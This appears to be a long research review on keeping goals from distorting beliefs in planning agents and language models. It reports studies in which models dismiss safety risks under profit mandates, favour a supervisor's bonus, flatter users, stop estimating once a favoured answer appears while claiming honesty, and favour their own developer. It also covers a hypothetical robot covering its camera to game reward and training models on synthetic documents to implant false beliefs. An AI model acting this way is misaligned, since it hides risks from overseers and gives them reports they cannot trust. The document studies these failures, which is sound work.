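The last column shows Levine's correction, which requires the planner to use the true dynamics, so that assuming success can change only its choice of action. The gamble's score is now its ordinary expected reward, 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1. The corrected planner still sometimes gambles, because the method also rewards variety. It gambles 29% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about once in 8,000 choices at 0.1. Without the correction, lowering the temperature makes the planner more optimistic.

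*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by dropping the imaginary success and giving each policy (a rule for choosing actions) a probability that depends on its expected return. The planner therefore averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes before it compares policies. The uncorrected method gives each lucky outcome its enormous weight first and averages afterwards.

### How much the correction helps

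According to *What type of inference is planning?* (2024), whether many of these methods differ depends on how random the dynamics are, and in a nearly predictable world the choice between them may matter little. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, tested planners with and without a correction for this optimism. In one test, an agent that could see only the squares around it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps. The uncorrected planner succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts and the corrected one in 89.

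That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the first planner failed because it was too optimistic about luck. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the failure to its inability to coordinate the steps. In another of their tests, the agent could take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a riskier reward of 1. An overoptimistic planner should have taken the risk, but the uncorrected planner chose the safe option in all 200 attempts. The corrected planner did worse, averaging 0.18. Neither read a clue that would have revealed where the larger reward was, an error that correcting the dynamics didn't fix.

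Agents built from sequence models, which learn to continue a record of events, can have a similar problem. Suppose the record covers 500 people who took the gamble and 500 who took the sure payment. About five ended with 10, and all five had gambled. If a designer has the model predict the action that comes before a score of 10, it will output gambling. In *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) study a structural flaw in agents made by naively conditioning such models on a goal. They prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces the flaw and improves its results.

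One commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* guessed that human brains might also make the planner's mistake when thinking about staying up late. Suppose staying up will make a person tired with probability 0.9, and feeling fresh tomorrow is worth 3 more to her than feeling tired. If her brain treats tiredness as something it can control, the formula lowers the probability of tiredness to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × e³), or 0.31. Another commenter argues that the error is hard to avoid in a system that uses the same machinery to reason from a desired outcome to an action or a perception. *Backchaining causes wishful thinking* similarly conjectures that the brain extended its older planning methods to beliefs, where each step is less certain.

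These suggestions are untested, and the exact formula probably doesn't describe people. It predicts much more distortion when the stakes rise, but a larger possible loss made little difference in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment.

### Models that predict only what matters

A world model that predicts everything spends much of its capacity on details that make no difference to any decision. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues described an alternative, which they called value equivalence. Leaving aside immediate rewards, a model P̃ is value equivalent to the true dynamics P if

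Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

for every way of valuing states, v, that the agent will need. The sums run over the possible next states s′. The model has to get the average value right, but it can be wrong about which states will occur.

Suppose a lever delivers a red token half the time and a blue token half the time. Red tokens are worth 10, blue ones nothing and green ones 5. A model that always predicts a green token is completely wrong about the tokens, but it gives the lever the correct average value of 5. If the goal changes so that blue tokens are worth 10 and the others nothing, the lever is still worth 5, but the model now gives it a value of 0 and the agent will ignore it. An ordinary world model, which predicts red and blue tokens equally often, would give the correct value using only the new token values.

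DeepMind's MuZero, published in its final form in 2020, is the best-known system of this kind. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without built-in rules. Its designers trained its model to predict rewards, the eventual result and MuZero's own choice of moves, but not to reconstruct the board or the screen. This let MuZero plan with a compact model that left out irrelevant detail.

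Later work suggests that MuZero's narrow model has drawbacks. Jinke He and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that differed from the ones it had learned from. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues had added a requirement that the model's internal prediction match its encoding of the next observation. Their system learned well from only about two hours of play per game. When experience is scarce, then, predicting more than value can help even if the goal never changes.

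A value-equivalent model doesn't meet the definition of goal-belief separation, because the probability it gives to a green token depends on what tokens are worth. But it isn't wishful, since it doesn't overvalue the lever and would make the same kind of mistake about an unpleasant outcome. One can think of it as an extreme version of letting goals direct attention, in which the agent learns only what its present goals require. Training it for more goals narrows the range of models that qualify, and only the true dynamics would serve every possible goal. Chu and colleagues judge world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible, which is a sensible test, but only for the goals it includes.

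### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, brings goals and beliefs closer together. It describes perception, learning and action as ways of reducing a single quantity, roughly the agent's surprise. Instead of a reward, the agent has a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the ones it prefers. For example, the theory represents an animal's preference for warmth as an expectation of being warm.

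*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) objects to building desired outcomes into inference in this way. Perception starts from something that has happened, but a desired outcome hasn't happened yet, so the agent can't treat it as an observation. Planning as inference avoids this problem by using a separate variable for success. But as the gamble shows, that variable prevents wishful thinking only if the planner also keeps the dynamics fixed.

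Defenders reply that active inference can keep preferences apart from predictions even though both are probabilities. Nuijten and colleagues, for example, write the predictive model and the preferences as separate terms. The agent picks the plan with the lowest score, and one part of that score, called risk, is the distance between the outcomes it predicts under the plan and those it prefers. Suppose the agent's preference for each outcome is proportional to exp(reward), and its predictions come straight from its world model. The gamble then has a risk of about 9.8 and the sure payment a risk of 9.0, so the agent takes the sure payment, while still believing that the gamble wins 1% of the time. The reply depends on how a designer carries out the inference, because the optimism could return if the calculation could also shift that prediction towards the preference.

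Under the theory, the agent also gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty. Nuijten and colleagues tested this in a maze with a prize in one of two arms and a clue that revealed which one. Their agent read the clue every time and always found the prize, while planners without the extra terms never read it and found the prize about half the time. Even without a reward for information, a planner would read the clue if it could foresee that the clue would reveal the prize's location. If the correct arm is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, a guess is worth 0 on average, and reading the clue first raises that to 1. In both cases, the goal affects where the agent looks but not what the clue means.

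Another reply is that an agent's expectation of success can be true because the agent acts on it. In the comments on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a designer of control systems says that a good temperature controller always predicts its target temperature, because if it predicted anything lower, it would add more heat. A second commenter objects that the controller can't choose the right amount of heat unless it predicts a different temperature for each setting.

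These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Suppose a controller predicts 64 degrees with the heater off, 67 at half power and 70 at full power, and its target is 70. It chooses full power and then expects 70. Its goal has changed its expectation by changing what it does, as a smoker's decision to quit can change how long she expects to live. The danger is that the heater may be weaker than in the controller's model, so that the room stays at 66 degrees while the controller still expects 70. The first commenter would correct the controller's model of itself so that it expects 66.

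Friston's account of movement is harder to fit into this pattern. He proposes that a person raises her arm by predicting the sensation of a raised arm, and her reflexes make the prediction true. Harriet Brown and colleagues argued in 2013 that her brain must temporarily give less weight to the sensory evidence that her arm is still down. If they are right, ordinary movement requires a brief and useful failure to keep goals and beliefs apart. The movement makes the false belief about the arm true within a fraction of a second, but no reflex does the same for a preferred belief about a disease or an election. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) uses the same framework to represent lasting bias.

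### Agents that interfere with their own inputs

An agent can keep its goals out of its beliefs and still falsify what its sensors receive. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite whatever its sensors receive from the world. They considered how highly capable agents with different aims would use it. An agent that wanted reward would show itself the highest possible reward. One that wanted to reach a goal defined by its observations would show itself those observations, and one that wanted to predict its inputs correctly would make them easy to predict. Only an agent that wanted knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, since it would already know what it had told the box to show.

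A cleaning robot's reward might be the number of dirty spots, out of ten, that its camera no longer detects. The robot's world model is accurate and predicts the following results.

| Plan | Spots actually removed | Reading from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for an hour | 8 | 8 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 10 |

If the robot ranks plans by the reading, it will cover the camera. It knows that the floor will stay dirty, so this isn't wishful thinking. An accurate model makes things worse here, because a robot that didn't understand its camera might never think of covering it. Once the camera is covered, the robot's beliefs about the floor will gradually go out of date, but they need not become too optimistic if it remembers why the picture is clean.

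The remedy is for the robot to rank plans by the state of the world its model predicts. Cleaning then scores 8 and covering the camera scores 0. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2012 as "model-based utility functions". Ranking plans this way also gives the robot a reason to keep its camera clean, because a working camera helps it find the dirt. The robot must judge every plan by its present model and present goal, including plans that would alter either of them. If it scored a plan by what it would believe afterwards, it could get a high score by damaging its own memory. It would then be much like the woman at risk of Huntington's disease who declines a test to protect a pleasant expectation.

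An agent that learns from reward may not want the reward itself. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes an agent's desires, meaning whatever leads it to choose one action over another, from the reward function that trained it. A robot that has always been rewarded for cleaning might come to value clean floors, and not want to cover its camera even if it knew that doing so would bring reward. It might instead come to value a camera image that shows no dirt, and its designers would find it hard to tell which of the two it valued.

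Hibbard's remedy has the same weakness when the world model is learned. Somebody has to identify the part of the model that represents the floor rather than the camera's view of it. If nothing ever covered the camera during training, a clean floor and a clean picture always occurred together, so the designers cannot tell from the robot's experience which part is which. They could cover the camera a few times and record the true state of the floor, but this would teach the robot only about the kinds of interference they had thought of.

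## Goals and judgement in language models

The designers of a planning agent can decide which of its parts a reward may adjust, but a language model isn't divided into such parts. One network processes the instruction, the evidence and the question as a single text and then continues that text, so an instruction about what to aim for can affect an answer about what is true. Recent experiments show that this sometimes happens, but it is much harder to establish whether the goal has changed a belief or only an answer.

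### One network and one text

A language model calculates a probability for every word (or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The text includes a company's standing instructions, the user's question, any attached documents and, in many models now, the reasoning steps the model writes before it answers. Savage's formula takes probabilities (P) and utilities (u) as separate inputs. A company that writes "maximise profit" above a safety report has supplied something like u, but the network has no separate input for it. Training may teach the model to keep that goal from changing its estimates of what is likely, but somebody has to test whether it does.

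Goals can also have a legitimate influence on a model through its prompt. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short messages before tasks they gave to five older models. When a message described the task as pointless, the models wrote shorter and worse answers. Promises of a reward had mixed effects.

A model can also treat a conclusion written into its text as evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a model choosing moves on a grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at 240 points and inserted a one-sentence claim that the move it already favoured was correct. The model's average probability for that move rose from 0.757 to 0.989. Looking at the grid again might have justified more confidence, but the inserted claim added no new information about the grid. Simon and Read's detective makes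 a similar mistake when he treats his own growing confidence as a second witness.

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a practical test. They infer a single number from a model's answers, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and check whether they can use it to predict how the model will respond to new prompts. They conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models. By this standard, a belief has to show up in many different answers, so a change in one answer is weak evidence that the belief has changed.

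### A profit mandate and three safety reports

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company. In each trial, a model read one document that described a possible safety problem and included an expert's reassurance about it. In the first document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was still below a reporting threshold. In the second, near-misses were several times as common on one shift as on the others, which a manager attributed to that shift's good reporting culture. In the third, an eye-irritation score fell on the boundary between two hazard categories, and the regulatory manager argued for the milder one.

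In a third of the trials, the models received no overall objective. In another third, they were told that their primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that they would be judged on avoiding two mistakes, escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. The remaining trials used a version that also listed the costs of both mistakes. Each model received every combination of document and instruction 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total. A panel of three language models then judged whether each answer had flagged the risk or dismissed it. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested.

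| | No mandate | Profit mandate | Profit mandate with costs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in risk-dismissing judgements | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Reasoning admitted the risk, then used money to dismiss it | 6.4% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The models also rated the risks as less severe. Without a mandate, they rated the risk "low" only 0.3% of the time, but low ratings appeared under both mandates. They acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of trials, whatever their instructions. The mandate changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, 56% of the reasoning traces included a financial argument for escalating, such as that an accident would cost more than an investigation. With it, 46% did, and the share using a financial argument to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. Kunda described directional goals in people,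 and So compares this change to them.

The effect varied widely between models. The mandate raised dismissals by about 21 points in OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 in Grok 3 Mini and by 12 in DeepSeek R1. ERNIE 4.5 and Seed 1.6 reacted mainly to the version that listed costs, while Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. With only eight models, this variation weakens the statistical evidence a little, and the effect just missed significance in one of So's five analyses. But the effect reappeared when So tested four models on scenarios from five other industries, where dismissals rose from 53.8% to 65.8%. It did not appear when a hazard was obvious, because every model escalated regardless of its objective.

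### Did the mandate change a belief?

So claims that the mandate changes what models perceive as well as what they report. The fall in escalation can't show this, because a model can escalate less without changing its estimate of the hazard. Suppose troubling the board needlessly does 1 unit of harm and missing a real hazard does 9. A model should then escalate whenever it thinks the chance of a hazard is above 10%. If the mandate leads it to count the harm of troubling the board as 2 units, the threshold rises to 2/11, or 18%. A model that puts the chance of a hazard at 15% will escalate in the first case and stay silent in the second, like the caretaker whose alarm depends on the losses at stake.

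So's main evidence is the severity ratings, which should have stayed the same if only the threshold had moved. But the ratings are outputs too, and because the models reasoned before filling in the form, a model that had already decided against escalating may have chosen a rating to match. As So also accepts, the form did not distinguish harm to people from harm to the business, and a model told to maximise profit could reasonably read "severity" as harm to the business. A better test would be to ask models for the probability that someone will be seriously hurt within a year, with and without the mandate, and check whether their answers also predict what they say about insurance, staffing and repairs.

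Another of So's arguments rests on a separate experiment with four models and 3,240 trials, which varied only the objective. A profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and objectives of growth or efficiency raised them by 9.7. A safety objective changed them by 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. If the models simply followed whatever direction they received, So argues, the safety objective should have made them more cautious.

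The models may not have had much room to become more cautious, because every prompt already included company policies that called for escalating worrying safety trends. In the main experiment, an odds ratio of 1.51 and a rise of 6.8 points imply that models dismissed the risk in about 18% of trials without a mandate. An equally strong effect towards caution, measured in odds, would have lowered this to about 13%. With roughly 360 trials for each objective, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect such a fall. Telling models to use "sound business judgment", without mentioning profit, also raised dismissals by 7.2 points. A businesslike tone alone may produce much of the effect.

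There is therefore good evidence that a mandate changes a system's recommendations, but weak evidence that it changes the system's beliefs. A board that relies on such a system will hear about fewer risks whether or not the system's beliefs have changed.

### Cues that work on people

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models. In one of the original studies, people judged a summary of a 2007 American energy law. Some first learned they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree with their party more. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion, which is a standard way to give people the goal of being accurate. The other studies covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

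Pate and colleagues compared how average support rose and fell across the experimental conditions in models and in people, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, and several were near zero or negative. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not make the answers more like people's. Many models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four studies.

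This is good evidence against using these models as substitutes for survey respondents, but it isn't evidence that goals don't affect their judgements. A goal could be influencing a model's answers even when the correlation is low. The model could react strongly to a directional cue but in a pattern that people don't share, or it could react to the cue just as people do but weigh the arguments differently.

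The results are also compatible because the experiments differed in whether they supplied a goal. A person told to justify her party affiliation already has a party, so the cue reminds her of an existing wish. Pate and colleagues gave their models no personality in the main tests, so the cue had little to evoke. The mandate in So's study states the goal explicitly.

Assigning a persona is another way to try to give a model a goal. Pate and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Saloni Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation and found biases resembling human motivated reasoning. But a persona is partly a request for imitation, so a model playing a partisan may be predicting a partisan's words without having any goal of its own. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that reasoning scores were 33% lower on average when a model played a physically disabled person than an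 able-bodied one. Those wrong answers serve no goal, so imitation of a stereotype seems the likelier cause. Personas also don't always reproduce human results. In one of their four studies, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles, and the answers still didn't follow the human pattern.

### Newer models with preferences of their own

The models So tested are older and mostly smaller than the strongest ones now available, and Pate and colleagues used some that are older still. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also studied a different effect, the influence of preferences that a model acquired in training and that the prompt doesn't mention.

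In Betley and colleagues' main test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that he has a bet with a friend. They will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain threshold and to a bad one if it is below. In half the trials, the causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should send the donation to the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

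The reasoning often looks like motivated stopping. In one trial, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. It estimated 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and then 36 million, repeatedly described its figures as honest, and stopped there. Ditto and Lopez's participants did something similar when they retested themselves after an unwelcome result. Stopping like this could produce a large bias even if each estimate were unbiased. If each new estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, a model that allows itself up to three attempts and stops at the first welcome one will finish on the side that benefits the good cause 87.5% of the time. Its mistake is to discard the earlier attempts. In Claude Opus 4.7, however, the estimates drifted steadily towards that side, which suggests that the individual steps were biased too.

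This is closer to a distorted belief than anything in So's experiment. A model is unlikely to have a stored figure for giraffe spots, so it has to work out an estimate as it reasons, and its preference affects that reasoning. Some models acknowledged this. Qwen3.6 often wrote that it should aim for the good cause, whereas Claude models usually claimed to be ignoring the bet.

The bet is artificial, and a model might treat it as a hint about what the user wants. Claude models were less biased when the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, so a tendency to please the user probably explains only part of the effect. Betley and colleagues also tried more ordinary questions. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic, which makes them.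 GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The models might have read this as a question about the particular company, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second test where that reading was implausible.

Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and because a small bias may only reflect a weaker preference about the outcome. Instructions can reduce bias. When users asked for fair ratings, Anthropic's coding agent stopped favouring answers labelled as coming from particular models, though OpenAI's did not.

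More reasoning is a less certain remedy. In a follow-up with only ten trials per condition, So found that the mandate's effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 at the highest reasoning setting. Most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested were less biased when they reasoned for longer. This could be a selection effect, because a model that starts out favouring the unwelcome conclusion tends to reason for longer, and some of those long attempts still end there, which would make long attempts look less biased even if the extra reasoning didn't help. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on 30 tests of familiar human biases, and the reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four model families.

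### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to say what its user wants to hear. Part of the explanation lies in how developers train models. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more common. In an idealised version of this training,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Caplin and Leahy's formula for wishful thinking has the same form, with approval now in place of pleasure.

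Suppose a user presents a flawed proof. Before this training, a model would point out the flaw 80% of the time and praise the proof 20%. If praise earns 1 more unit of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of praise by e², or 7.4. The model will then praise the proof 65% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about mathematics. A rater who spots the flaw will reward the correction instead, so training should increase praise most where raters can't check the answer.

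Some direct evidence supports this mechanism. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing answers tended to favour those that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a persuasive but wrong answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the change.

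Measuring sycophancy is difficult because a user's opinion can be evidence. If users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, a model should become less confident after an objection. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted a change of answer as sycophantic. Models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, but about three-quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. Only the remaining changes, about 15% of all cases, clearly made the answer worse.

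Results from 2026 suggest the problem continues. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that every model it tested tended to favour information consistent with the user's stated beliefs. The tendency was weakest in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and strongest in Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) says sycophancy worsens with scale, but the studies it cites for this are from 2022 and 2023, and later training may have changed the pattern.

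A model may favour someone who has expressed no opinion. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight mostly older models how much an invented company should spend on research or marketing. Cutting the budget would lift the year's profit, and in some trials this would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The bonus increased the recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget when models reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3% when they reported to an outside auditor. So and Imas call the difference between these increases loyalty capture, and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test).

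A follow-up supports this further. The increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor, but 4.2 when it went to another executive. Telling models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them reduced the effect by about four-fifths, whereas asking them to consider all stakeholders barely reduced it. The models were making recommendations about spending, so the results don't show that they had come to think the research less valuable.

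### Looking for the true answer inside the model

Researchers can sometimes look for a model's beliefs without relying on its answers. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. Another, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity partway through the network makes the model more likely to produce. If a model goes along with a claim while the lens repeatedly detects words such as "false" and "mistaken", the model has probably not accepted the claim.

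Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the lens on Qwen3-8B, a small model. When they put a false fact in its prompt, the model sometimes went along with it but almost always said it came from the prompt. The lens picked up words about falsity much more than when the prompt was empty. Most of these readings were taken while the model processed text written by another model, which might have provoked the disagreement, but the result was similar when it had read only the prompt.

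In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective. With these prompts, their probes classified most of the false claims as true and the correct ones as false. Yet the model often abandoned those false claims when a second model argued against them. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement. For now, whether researchers find that a model still marks the true answer internally seems to depend partly on how they test it.

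Neither study tested sycophancy or a profit mandate. Applying such tools to So's experiment could show whether the mandate changes how a model represents the risk. The model's written reasoning can't settle this question. In one trial, a model calculated that a cut would secure the bonus and wrote that the bonus shouldn't drive the decision, then justified the cut to the chief executive on other grounds. So and Imas point out that this doesn't prove concealment, since the justification was meant to be shorter than the reasoning.

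### Facts that depend on the question

Language models can also have fragmented knowledge. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could usually name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but was much less likely to name her son when asked about her. Elga and Rayo's phone book has the same limitation. Models can answer in either direction when both names are in the prompt, so the problem is in retrieving what they learned in training.

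Slocum and colleagues studied fragmentation by giving models new beliefs. They generated about 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, and trained a model on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used many of these beliefs in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and usually kept them even when told that its training had included something false. Asking the model to reason for longer made little difference, because it rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on.

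Implanted claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. One model was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Like Egan's man in Princeton, it relied on different information for different tasks. A stricter probe could also distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, since the probe may have detected traces left by the unusual language of the training documents.

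Sutradhar and Roger deliberately made a belief depend on context. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Afterwards, when they put a new false fact there, the model often treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions it did so 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% before training. The lens no longer showed signs that the model regarded the fact as false, but the model abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than a model trained on that one fact.

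In Elga and Rayo's terms, the marked part of the prompt selects a row of the model's access table, so whoever writes the prompt chooses which beliefs the model will use. A profit mandate might work similarly, without changing what the model has learned. In So's experiment, models without a mandate often argued that accidents cost more than investigations, and the mandate may have made models less likely to retrieve that argument.

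## A predictor trained to have no goals

Nothing in the structure of a language model prevents goals from influencing its estimates. The Scientist AI is a proposed system whose central part, the Predictor, would have no goals. The Predictor would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and other software would decide what to do with the estimate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the system in 2025, and LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded, is trying to build it. The proposal is probably the most complete plan so far for separating goals from beliefs in AI. However, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor, and the safety argument rests on untested assumptions.

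In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to solve the problem of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They think language models acquire it by learning to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then by being rewarded for answers that people approve of, which can also produce sycophancy. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare their ideal to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way whoever is beneath the tree. By their strict standard, a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but one trained to count mistakes about one category double does. The caretaker also failed this standard when he let his dread of fire raise his estimate.

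### Recording who said what

The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites the training data so that every record in it is true. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the Flat Earth Society claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², which is meant to explain why things fall. The rewritten record is that the society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Whether the Earth really is accelerating upward becomes a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the system has to infer. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements go into the data as facts, and everything else goes in as a "communication act" with its source, place and date.

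Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with posts saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would start to say so too, much as Slocum and colleagues' model learned the wrong temperature for baking cakes from documents that presented it as correct. A system trained on contextualised data would mainly learn about the people who write such posts.

The posts may also make the claim more credible, depending on how the Predictor explains them. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Earth is flat. Measurements show that gravity is slightly stronger near the poles than near the equator, which would be very surprising if a flat Earth were accelerating upward as one piece. If this evidence divides the odds by 10,000, they fall to 1 to 990,000. The Predictor then reads twenty posts saying the Earth is flat. If it treats each post as independent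 evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true, the posts multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, and the probability rises to 51%. If it infers that members of one society would have written the posts whether or not the Earth is flat, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 990,000.

Contextualisation leaves the Predictor to draw that conclusion, but preserves the information about sources that the Predictor would need. Bengio and colleagues' model also has variables that represent which statements ended up in the data. A perfect Predictor would therefore allow for how its evidence was selected, which many of Enke's participants failed to do.

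Nobody has published a working method for this stage. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm, and the sorting will sometimes be difficult. They offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is a conclusion from many observations. Someone has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to treat as facts. Mistakes could be serious because the Predictor in the formal model treats recorded facts as certain, so no later evidence could correct a false one. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking the data for suspicious records and making the system more cautious where the sorting may be wrong.

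In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked about attackers who might exploit the sorting to plant false claims. He answered that only data known to be true would be marked as fact. This would help, but it would leave the system few marked facts about politics, relationships and most other everyday subjects.

### Explaining the records

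The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and gives a probability

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where D is the contextualised data. P is the Bayesian posterior, starting from a prior that favours simpler causal explanations. Calculating it exactly would mean considering every possible explanation of the data, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate it. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a statement a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3, the answer is 0.6. The Predictor has no drive to run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

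A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might help explain a record, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. When a record says that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. For the flat-Earth record, it might propose that the Earth is accelerating upward and that the society needs a substitute for gravity. The Predictor might give the first statement a probability of one in a million and the second 0.95. Requiring the Explainer to propose "x is true" is meant to make up for the shortage of marked facts, because it trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true even on subjects where the data contain only claims.

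The system can then use these statements to answer new questions by averaging over whether they are true:

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z),

where z runs over the possible combinations of true and false for the proposed statements. Suppose a user asks whether a dropped ball will accelerate slightly faster at the South Pole than in Quito. If the whole Earth is accelerating upward together, the probability is perhaps 0.01, and if it isn't, 0.99. The first possibility has almost no weight, so the answer is 0.99. The system can show the user the intermediate statements as well as the number. It can also answer a different question, whether the society will repeat its claim next year, with a high probability. Someone who asks an ordinary language model about the shape of the Earth has no sure way of telling which of these two questions it has answered.

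Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and the Predictor the estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it will impartially assess any misleading or self-serving arguments the generator produces. This can seem too trusting, since a lawyer can influence even a fair judge by choosing which arguments the judge hears.

The generator can't move a perfectly consistent estimator's answer by choosing which statement to propose, because the estimator averages over the statement being true and being false, weighting each case by its probability. Suppose the probability of y is 0.5, and the generator proposes a statement that would raise it to 0.9 if true. If the statement has a probability of 0.2, and y has a probability of 0.4 when the statement is false, the average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is still 0.5. The same equation explains why the average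 belief stayed fixed for the reader who stopped when favourable reports were two ahead.

But a real estimator will make mistakes. If it wrongly gives the statement a probability of 0.6, the average rises to 0.7, and a generator with a stake in y could look for statements that the estimator misjudges in this way. Bengio and colleagues' training would penalise such inconsistencies. The safety of the division of labour therefore depends on how consistent the Predictor has become on the questions the Explainer raises.

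The scheme also assumes that "x is true" means the same thing to the Predictor as it does to us. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should, because one fact can explain many reports in different languages and contexts, which is simpler than explaining each report separately. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of these statements might drift.

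### Deciding what to release

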